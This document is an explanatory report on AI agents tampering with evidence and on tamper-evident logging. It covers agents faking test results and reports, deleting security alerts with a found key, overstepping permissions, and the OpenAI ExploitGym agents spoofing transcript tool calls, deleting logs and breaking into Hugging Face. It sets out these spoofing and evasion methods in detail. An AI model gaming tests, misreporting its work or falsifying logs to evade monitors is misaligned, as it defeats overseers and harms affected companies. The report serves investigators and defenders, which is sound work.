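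Anthropic's automated monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its programming agent, and found none in transcripts from the final version of the model. These rates include only the cover-ups that were detected, and Anthropic warns that they may be higher in work where the possibility of a cover-up is more obvious.

In both episodes Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. Researchers can match some patterns of this activity, called features, to concepts such as malware or concealment. Anthropic also used a tool that turns the activity at a given moment into a short English description. When the model got round the permissions, it designed its method to remove itself after running. According to a comment in the code, this would keep later file comparisons clean, and Anthropic accepts that this reason is technically plausible. But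 features linked to strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the cleanup, and the tool's description of the step was "cleanup to avoid detection".

In the database episode, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active only after the answer appeared. This evidence can distinguish an innocent start from a dishonest continuation, which file records alone rarely do. But it is indirect. Researchers assign the labels to features, and Anthropic examined only two transcripts and reports no comparison between them and ordinary cleanup work. Whether such activity amounts to legal intent is a separate question.

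Cheating and concealment don't necessarily rise together. Anthropic cut off transcripts of misconduct just before the act and had two versions of the model continue them, one trained only to predict text and one that had finished its training. The finished model cheated on tasks more often but deceived or concealed somewhat less. The comparison is rough because it is hard to define how a text predictor would naturally behave as a programming agent.

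Agents can also overwrite records that belong to someone else. OpenAI observed that its Codex programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the run. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving them alone. An agent that reverts such edits may only be trying to restore the files it remembers, but the user's version can still be lost.

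### Removing alerts

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-5.3-Codex could attack simulated computer networks. In one scenario it had to learn the network's detection rules and use them to evade the defences. Its first attempts set off so many alerts that the system notified the model and stopped it from completing the task. The model then found a key in a set-up log, used it to enter the system that collected the alerts, deleted the alerts and retrieved its target.

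OpenAI discovered this when it analysed the runs, and closed the gap. The model kept trying similar things without success, and once tried to figure out how the logging program worked. The alerts had looked like an external log, but the key made them alterable.

This is the clearest parallel to clearing a log on a Windows computer. However, OpenAI had assigned the model the role of attacker, and the point of the exercise was to evade the defences. The case is therefore much better evidence of what the model could do than of a tendency to hide misconduct in ordinary work. The alerts also helped decide whether the model could finish, so deleting them was partly an attack on the scorer. OpenAI ran each scenario 16 times but does not report how many of those runs involved the model deleting alerts.

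### Fabricating results and reports

Transluce's second measure was "overselling", in which an agent led the user to believe that the work was more complete or better tested than the transcript supported. Severe cases, meaning flagrant or consequential ones, appeared in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Smyth and colleagues found false claims of completeness far more often, but they counted every such claim.

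In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product and record the user's decisions for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen replies came back empty. The agent invented an answer each time and saved the list as the user's decisions. The user noticed because nobody had asked them any questions. The agent left the empty replies in the same transcript as its invented answers, whereas human forgers usually try to make a false record fit the data around it.

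Early versions of Mythos Preview came closest to planting evidence. When users asked the model to find security flaws in a piece of software, it occasionally inserted a flaw and then presented it as one that was already there. Anthropic saw this only in isolated copies of the software, never in the software itself. It estimated from monitoring that less than 0.0002% of the model's responses showed clearly dishonest behaviour of this kind.

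The best-known case of fabrication is much less well documented. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reported his claim that the agent deleted a database despite his instructions not to change any code without permission. Cybernews' *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025) reported his further claims that the agent hid bugs by inventing data and reports, and lied about test results.

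Gizmodo, following Lemkin's posts, placed the first fabrications around the fourth day of the project, before the agent deleted the database. Those fabrications can't have been meant to cover up the deletion, which is how some reports described all this. They may instead have hidden bugs, as Lemkin claimed.

The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't reverse the deletion. He recovered the data anyway, and Fortune (2025) reported his view that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit blamed "hallucination", according to SFist (2025). Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. The public account rests mainly on what Lemkin and the company said. Lemkin also said that the agent "admitted it lied on purpose", but that admission is itself a record the agent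 wrote about its own work.

### What agents admit

In Ghosh's experiments, agents disclosed more about their cheating when asked. When Ghosh requested a final report, the agents named the special case in all 55 cheats that succeeded. While working, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mentioned it in none of their 52 successful cheats, mostly because they wrote no visible text.

In a smaller pilot, Ghosh gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, 12 impossible tasks without forbidding it to edit the tests. In nine of them, the model edited the contradictory test and declared the work done, but it also described the edit in its report. A check based only on its actions would have wrongly counted all nine as false claims of success.

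The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sets models hacking tasks with fixed limits and counts it as cheating if a model goes outside them or breaks an explicit rule. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for attempts, and it treats its rates as lower bounds because this monitor may miss cases. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions and attacking systems outside the task, so the rates don't measure evidence tampering.

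When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they didn't reliably acknowledge the attempts, and they described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often left out the cheating too. In the most extreme case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI's security system raised an alert without relying on anything the model reported.

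These results are compatible because the studies differed. Ghosh asked three models from one company for a general report about one simple kind of shortcut. AISI asked directly about wrongdoing, after a wider range of conduct, and some models described their actions as allowed. An investigator loses little by asking an agent what it did, since an admission can show where to look, but a denial is very weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong.

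### Losses without concealment

Agents have also destroyed a lot of data when they had nothing to hide. In July 2026 the investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted most of the files in his home directory, the folder that holds a user's own files. According to AI Incident Database's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Agent Reportedly Deleted Most Files*, he had given OpenAI's Codex agent a cleanup task, and a helper agent got the location of a folder wrong. Shumer stopped the deletion partway through. Techzine reported that other developers had lost files and entire live databases.

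Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the model had usually been trying to set up a temporary folder when it made "an honest mistake" and deleted the home directory instead. He added that this mostly happened when users gave the agent full access without the usual protections (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

The pattern of deletions supports this explanation, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in it. An agent hiding a failed test would probably remove only the record of the failure. These deletions included files unrelated to the task, in a place where the owner was bound to notice.

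A command log can make an accident easier to establish. In December 2025 Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis from the surviving log, which contained a deletion command listing three project folders followed by the user's entire home directory. The project folders make it plausible that the agent was cleaning up and included the home directory by mistake.

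At PocketOS, a company that manages data for car rental firms, an agent deleted the live database and then admitted it at length. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* relays the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who was using the programming tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. Crane said a cloud provider then deleted the backups, and the company had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment, had not checked, and had broken the rules it had been given.

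This confession is no more reliable than a denial. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and a long apology fits when the user has just lost a database. Gizmodo's writer saw no reason to trust the agent to assign blame accurately. An investigator can still use the confession as a list of claims to check. The agent's commands would show what it deleted and whether it had looked anything up first, and the cloud provider's logs might show what happened to the backups.

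Even an honest accident like this could count as spoliation if PocketOS had been expecting a lawsuit over one of the lost bookings.

### When the transcript records the tampering

In most of these cases, someone discovered or confirmed the conduct by reading a transcript. An agent normally has to send its commands through software that stores them, so the record may contain the exact change, its time and sometimes the agent's reasons. Few investigations of people start with evidence this good. When a person wipes a disk, for example, investigators look for traces left by accident.

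This advantage disappears if the agent can change the transcript. Ghosh demonstrated the problem with a script that rewrote a copy of the transcript inside the agent's working environment. The rewrite hid two tool calls from a simple automated judge, but a signed log outside that environment still held them. Acting on its own, Sonnet 5.5 never touched its transcript in 40 runs, though this is a small sample from one model. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI bypassed the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the company's research infrastructure, so storing a log outside an agent's working environment may not keep it out of the agent's reach.

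| What the agent does | Closest forensic technique | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or disables a test | Attack on forensic tools and processes | Editing tests is normal programming work, and an investigator can often run the old test again |
| Special-cases code to fit a test | Counterfeiting evidence | The recorded pass is accurate, and the special case is visible in the code |
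| Suspends a required review | Eliminating the source of evidence | The agent may do it openly, and a colleague can still review the code later |
| Deletes failing tests or output | Artifact wiping | Cleaning up files is part of the job, and a new run may reproduce the failure |
| Keeps edits out of version history | Eliminating the source of evidence | The transcript may still hold the edits and the steps that hid them |
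| Removes security alerts | Log clearing | In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the model was playing an attacker and the alerts affected whether it could finish |
| Invents results, decisions or flaws | Planting artifacts | The agent may leave contradictory output in the same transcript |
| Deletes a home directory or database by mistake | File wiping, in effect only | The loss is indiscriminate and easy to notice |

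## What could investigators establish after OpenAI's agents had falsified some of their own records?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. More than a thousand agents had been exchanging messages without permission, and some had falsified entries in their own transcripts, which were the main evidence of what they had all done. OpenAI published an account of its investigation into its own agents, and Hugging Face published one of its investigation into the intrusion. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a third account after spending six days at OpenAI's offices.

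### The message board and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which each agent must break into a program through a known flaw. The agent proves that it succeeded by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data that the program protects. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another.

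OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but on 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

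Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. They called an agent that had already seen its calculated flag "poisoned", because its transcript would give it away. Agents therefore looked for ways to make their transcripts show a legitimate break-in. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI didn't check transcripts this way, and any of these agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flag.

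### False entries and deleted logs

At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined showed clear interest in altering them. An earlier estimate, based on looser criteria, was around 50%. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the recorded command or output differed from what the machine had run or produced. All the spoofed calls they found were small tests. In one, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript gives the output as "SPOOFTEST" and there was no pause.

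The false entries became harder to detect over a few days. By the end of 9 July at least 30 transcripts contained an altered tool call, but agents could only add false text to a genuine output, so an investigator could compare the two. On 11 July they began to replace the whole output, which left no genuine output in the entry for comparison. Later that day they could make a transcript show one command while the machine ran another.

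Even in the most advanced version, an agent had to set up the deception first, and its transcript recorded those steps, so a reader who found them would know where to stop trusting the tool calls. The agent also couldn't receive any output that its transcript didn't show.

Spoofing left existing transcript entries in place, and those were what a poisoned agent most needed to remove. Some agents found logs of their activity in their working environment and edited or deleted them, though they usually recognised that these copies were not authoritative. One reasoned that an outside scorer "likely still sees raw, but perhaps deletion helps". The deletions did not affect the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received, because a separate system had made them.

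In every case the investigators saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. Agents made little effort to falsify their written reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. The reasoning helped them a great deal, because an agent that had just faked an output often said so in the next line.

The experiments also left unintended traces. Botched attempts could cut an agent off from its tools or crash its environment. One transcript ends about 22 seconds after the agent's first successful spoof. On the evening of 9 July an agent warned others to stop one kind of test because the volunteers had gone silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before that warning, the most in any five-minute interval for 16 hours. The timing suggests that the tests had stopped them, but the investigators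 didn't confirm this.

### Testing the records for gaps

The first transcripts OpenAI shared, about 285 in all, left out most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could easily miss agents that had done less obvious work. Wijk and colleagues tested the set by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the point in a transcript where an agent had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find who had written only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then tried about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them.

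OpenAI responded with 1,196 transcripts, which it had chosen by a simple search for the board's address. Some were already in the first set. Wijk and colleagues again drew 100 messages and this time traced 93 to the exact tool call. They matched six more to an agent but did not find the call, in some cases because the transcript ended too early or was missing the relevant section. They could not identify the author of the remaining message.

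The investigators concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. One miss in a sample of 100 suggests a share of about 99%, but the true share could be as low as about 95%. The test covers only agents that posted messages. An agent that falsified its transcript without using the board would probably not be in the data. The 7% is therefore a rate among agents that used the board, and is weak evidence of the rate among the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

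Tracing messages also helped establish who had written them. Anyone could post to the board under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another. At least 19 agents then published keys for signing their messages. Proposals for signed agent logs rely on the same technique. Wijk and colleagues were at first unsure whether a name always belonged to the same agent, but they no longer had to rely on the name once they could find the tool call that posted a message.

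They also used the transcripts to check the board, searching for agents trying to delete or edit messages. They found several attempts but none that succeeded. When they compiled a list of messages from the transcripts, they got about 110,000, compared with about 70,000 in OpenAI's copy of the board. They attribute most of the surplus to messages that agents tried to post but couldn't, for example because the messages were too long, and some of it to double counting. That is plausible, but deleted messages would also create a surplus.

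Deletion is harder to rule out because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the package server. According to OpenAI's own table of events, agents forged administrator credentials on 13 July, and other agents regained that access on 19 July. An administrator could probably have removed messages easily. Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from the 19 July break-in. They thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board, partly because agents had little reason to, but they couldn't exclude it.

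### Rebuilding the clock

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. Without those, nobody could say which agent had discovered something and which had copied it. Wijk and colleagues looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for instance from a web server's reply, and spread the entries in between evenly. If an agent saw time $t_a$ at entry $a$ and time $t_b$ at entry $b$, then an entry $k$ between them gets the time

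$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a).$$

Suppose an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:10 at entry 120. Entry 105 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 14:02:30. The estimate will be wrong if one of the twenty steps took nine of the ten minutes.

The investigators measured the error by hiding one known time and estimating it from its neighbours, which they did about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. However, known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly measured the error where times were easy to estimate.

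OpenAI also retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. In ten cases, the agent had seen the time, and the investigators' figures were right to within seconds. The other ten figures were estimates, and they were right to within a few minutes. The investigators had taken their clock readings from tool outputs, which some agents had learned to fake. Several false readings that agreed with one another might have passed the larger test, but they would not have matched OpenAI's times, so this check is useful despite the small sample. Nobody has reported an agent faking the time in this incident.

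The reconstructed times agree closely with OpenAI's table of events. Wijk and colleagues put the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers at about 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. They put the first command an agent ran there at around 16:00, and OpenAI puts it at 16:07. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines for some technical details. The two accounts differ on some facts. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Wijk and colleagues report two working ones, while OpenAI reports 14.

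The order of some events remains uncertain. At least three agents seem to have spoofed a tool call before the agent whose version spread across the board, but errors in the estimated times could also explain that apparent order. Another apparent spoof seemed older than the board. The investigators suspect that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was badly wrong, or that the entry wasn't a spoof.

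### What Hugging Face could see from outside

Hugging Face began its investigation without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous system running on an unknown model. The company first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It reported finishing in hours what would usually take days, and used the analysis partly to separate real damage from decoy activity.

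Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) put 7,677 of them on 11 July. Hugging Face considered it impractical to reconstruct so many actions by hand, according to the extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

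Most of this material came from the attackers' side. The agents had taken over a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) that a customer of another company had rented, and they used it as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there while fighting off the intrusion. The agents had full administrative control of the sandbox, so they could have altered these logs. The figure of 17,600 covers only the actions Hugging Face recovered, and nobody knows how many it missed.

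Hugging Face then matched these actions with logs from its own platform. If the sandbox log contains a command that requests a certain file, and Hugging Face's server log shows the same request at the same moment, an agent would have had to alter both records to fake the match. If the sandbox entry has no counterpart, the request may have failed before it arrived or gone somewhere else, or the entry may be false. The platform's logs weren't entirely safe from tampering either, since OpenAI reports that agents gained full control of at least one of Hugging Face's production machines. The agents had also encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces, and Hugging Face deciphered most but not all of it.

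OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. These matches are strong evidence because the two companies kept their records separately, and the matches don't depend on anything an agent wrote about itself.

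The records were less clear about why the agents did it. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test solutions, and OpenAI describes the attack in similar terms. Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' reasoning. They had a model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it judged that about 60% mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. An agent would download the same private dataset for either purpose, so it was hard to tell the purpose from the commands alone. The investigators didn't check these classifications closely, and many agents gave several reasons.

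### What stayed uncertain

Each agent worked in a closed-off environment called a container, and some evidence disappeared when containers reset. A reset erased recent entries from the transcript and returned the agent's memory to an earlier state, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages it had evidently written and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

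Wijk and colleagues estimate that they are missing 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board because of resets. Other transcripts stop too early, and the investigators think they had a little over 90% of the board's activity overall. The missing activity may not be typical. Some poisoned agents wanted a reset because it might wipe the evidence against them. The investigators found no sign that any agent deliberately caused one, but they saw weak evidence that experiments with spoofing had triggered some resets. If so, the lost stretches would contain more tampering than average.

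OpenAI also controlled what the outside team could see. It set the period under investigation and supplied all the data. The team could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems for it. OpenAI stated that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the team noticed no sign that it had. Before publication, OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigations, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

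Tracing the messages partly guarded against this dependence on OpenAI. It showed how much was missing from the first set of transcripts, and OpenAI then supplied most of it. But the board's contents also came from OpenAI, so tracing can expose a careless selection of transcripts but can't detect an agent that was removed from both the transcripts and the board. Nothing suggests that OpenAI removed an agent in this way.

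The agreed period ended on 13 July, before the agents had their best opportunities to tamper. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model broke much further into OpenAI's infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security-monitoring tool. OpenAI's table of events lists no use of those credentials. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this break-in could have given agents new ways to change logs, including logs from the days the researchers studied.

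The last difficulty was analyzing the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), far too many for three people to read. The team gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

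The analysing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and described it as "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The agent that analysed the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying about its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

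This weakness affects some findings more than others. A person can check a reported spoofed tool call by reading the entry, but there is no entry to check when the model reports finding nothing. The model's first search for deception missed all the spoofing, and even the later search designed to find it missed spoofing by the agent that had founded the board. The figure of 96 is therefore a minimum. The conclusions that no agent rewrote old entries, and that agents rarely tried to deceive people, depend much more on how thoroughly the model searched. OpenAI's own review also found little sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

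Wijk and colleagues give another reason to doubt that large-scale falsification occurred. The spoofs they saw were crude, and a deception that erased every sign of itself would have been a big step up. They would have expected to find some cases in between, but found none. This argument has some force because the agents shared their methods so freely that one agent's improvement soon appeared in the transcripts of others. It would be weaker for an agent that worked alone. The team also hadn't searched the board thoroughly for posts announcing that an agent had erased all signs of a deception.

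### Did the tampering reach the logs?

The reports that OpenAI and the outside team published in August seem to contradict each other. OpenAI acknowledges that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but says none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues write that agents used the spoofing technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts". They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication and didn't check its claims. But OpenAI had received a draft with their spoofing findings a week earlier, so it probably knew about them.

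Both statements could be correct if OpenAI meant that nobody had changed a log after the system wrote it. An agent can spoof a tool call without changing the log, by interfering with the machine that carries out its commands. The logging system then stores the false output that the machine returns. In the "SPOOFTEST" case, the transcript accurately records what the model sent and received, but not what the machine did.

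Neither organisation offers this interpretation. It fits the finding that agents altered new entries but, as far as anyone could see, never old ones. It fits OpenAI's wording less well, because OpenAI's sentence is about attempts to manipulate "tool trajectories", the sequences of commands and outputs. Most readers would say that a false output in a log has affected the log.

Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one the outside team received, though Wijk and colleagues guess that a scorer that checked transcripts would have used ones like theirs. OpenAI's statement may also rest on different cases, since the passage covers training as well as evaluation, and only the attempts that OpenAI observed. Or OpenAI may have meant that the tampering changed no grades, which would be unsurprising if no scorer was reading the transcripts.

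If the interpretation is right, a monitor could read a perfectly preserved log and still believe that an agent had run a harmless command when it had run a different one. OpenAI could settle much of the question of which explanation is correct by looking up the "SPOOFTEST" call in the log that its monitors read. If the entry shows the same command and the same false output, the monitors would have been as exposed to the deception as the outside team. If it shows the command that the machine ran, OpenAI has a second record that the agents failed to falsify.

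## How can a log be kept so that the party it describes cannot rewrite it?

Whether an agent can rewrite the log of its own work depends on who creates the entries, who stores them and who holds the keys that protect them. An agent that has the signing key can make a forged entry look genuine.

The simplest defence is remote logging, sending each entry to another machine as soon as a program creates it. The agent's machine needs permission to add entries there, but not to change or delete them. This fails if the agent obtains credentials with more permissions, as GPT-5.3-Codex did before it deleted the security alerts.

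Entries also have to leave the machine quickly. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that other researchers had demonstrated on ordinary Linux logging. The logger holds events in a queue for a moment before saving them, so an intruder who takes over the machine fast enough can alter the entries about the break-in before they are saved.

The operator usually runs the remote machine, so outsiders still have to trust the operator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that this is true even of an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no changes. Trusting the operator is enough for some purposes. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of the US standards institute NIST has called for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves, which an operator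 could provide with its own well-guarded server.

### Write-once storage

Write-once storage prevents a record from being changed or erased after it is written. A recordable CD does this physically. Many commercial products instead use ordinary disks with software that blocks overwriting, so they protect records only as well as that software does. Crosby and Wallach, computer scientists at Rice University, raise this objection to "write-only" appliances in the slides for their work on tamper-evident logs.

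US securities law shows how a regulator can require such storage. Rule 17a-4 tells broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, how to preserve their records. According to a guide by the SEC, the regulator that wrote the rule, a firm that kept these records electronically once had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Amendments that the Federal Register (2022) published in November of that year kept this option and added another. A firm may now use a system with an audit trail that allows it to re-create an original record after someone has altered, overwritten or erased it, as Today's General Counsel's *Why Did the SEC Update Drop the WORM-Only Requirement?* (2022) explains. ("WORM" stands for "write once, read many".)

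Suppose a record shows that a customer placed an order at 10:02, and a clerk wants to change the time to 10:20. Write-once storage would reject the change, so the clerk could only add a second record. A system with an audit trail could accept the change but would have to keep enough information to restore 10:02. The audit trail helps only if the clerk can't edit it too.

### Hash chains

Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident even on storage that someone can rewrite. The basic tool is a hash function, which turns data of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

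Storing a hash beside each entry would achieve little, because anyone who edited the entry could compute a new hash for it. A hash chain therefore makes each hash depend on the one before:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\text{record}_i$ is the text of entry $i$, and $h_0$ is a fixed starting value. The log below has three entries, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

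| Entry | Record | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14 ran tests, 2 failed | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:16 edited test file | 7c1e | b40a |
| 3 | 09:17 ran tests, all passed | b40a | 25d9 |

To check the log, an auditor starts from 0000, recomputes each hash from the record and the previous hash, and compares the result with the stored value. If someone deletes entry 2, the check fails because entry 3 still lists b40a as the previous hash, but the entry now before it has the hash 7c1e. If they also change b40a to 7c1e, the check still fails because hashing 7c1e with record 3 gives something like e3f7, not the stored 25d9.

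The tamperer can also replace 25d9 with e3f7. The log now has two entries, every hash is correct, and the check passes. In a longer log, the tamperer would have to recompute every hash after the deletion, which a computer can do in moments. The only remaining sign is that the log ends in e3f7 instead of 25d9, and this shows only if someone kept a copy of 25d9 where the tamperer can't reach it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that decides which tool calls an agent may make, is designed to address this problem. One function checks the log's hash chain and reports the first break and whether the cause is a missing sequence number, a wrong previous hash or a wrong hash for the entry itself. Another returns the latest hash so that the operator can store it outside the system, where it cannot be changed. Without that outside copy, a privileged user could rewrite the whole log unnoticed.

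### Outside timestamps

A timestamping service can hold the outside copy and also attest to its date. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta described how to do this in 1991. A client sends the service only the hash of a document, so the service never sees the contents. The service adds the date and time and signs the result with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

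A corrupt timestamping service could still sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta therefore linked the certificates in a chain, so that each one depends on those issued before it. To backdate a certificate, the service would have to fit it between certificates that other customers already hold.

A timestamp shows that a record existed by a certain time, but not how much older it is or whether it is true. An operator could invent a log for the whole of March, have it timestamped on 2 April, and get a valid certificate for 2 April. Timestamps issued throughout March would be much better evidence, because the operator would have had to falsify the log as the work went along, before knowing what an investigator would later ask.

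### Merkle trees

The latest hash covers every entry in the chain, but checking a single entry against it takes a lot of work. To show that the first entry belongs to a million-entry log, the log's keeper would have to give the auditor all the later entries, which may be confidential, to recompute the chain.

A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs so that an auditor can check that one entry is in the log without seeing the others. Suppose a log has four entries with hashes $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The logger computes $H(a,b)$ and $H(c,d)$, then hashes those two results together to get the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the logger supplies the entry, $d$ and $H(a,b)$. The auditor hashes the entry to get $c$, hashes $c$ with $d$, hashes $H(a,b)$ with the result, and checks that this gives the root. The auditor learns only $d$ and $H(a,b)$ about the other three entries.

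For a log of $n$ entries, the proof needs $\log_2 n$ hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. Twenty hashes are enough for a million entries, and with SHA-256 they take up 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a tamper-evident log designed for an untrusted logger. Auditors can demand proof that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log extends the one they saw before. The second proof matters because a dishonest logger might keep two histories and show a different one to each auditor. The prototype handled more than 1,750 events and 8,000 audits a second. But the design works only if auditors request proofs and compare the root hashes they have received.

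In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) applied these methods to agents. Their recorder links the agent's actions in a hash chain, gathers every 100 into a Merkle tree, links the root to that of the previous batch, and publishes the 32-byte result on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. To compare the protections, they tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A hash chain alone detected nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions. It missed changes to the last entry because no later entry depended on it, but adding the Merkle tree detected those changes too.

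Neither detected an alternative history with correctly recomputed hashes. Only comparison with the published roots detected it, at all ten positions. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so they are better evidence that the software works than of how it would perform against a resourceful opponent.

Publishing more often costs more but leaves less of the log open to rewriting. At one event a second, a batch of 100 leaves the latest 100 seconds exposed. The team measured how much computation each publication used on a test network and estimated that publishing 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum chain. Batches of ten would cut the exposed period to ten seconds and raise the cheaper figure to about $23. Blockchain fees vary a lot, so these prices are only a guide.

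Most operators don't need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler for two parties who agree on one in advance. They argue for a blockchain when parties end up in a dispute without having agreed on anyone to trust.

### Keys that protect the past

An agent that takes over the logging machine can still rewrite entries made since the last outside deposit. These may be the most important entries, because they could show how the agent got in. Forward security is one way to protect them.

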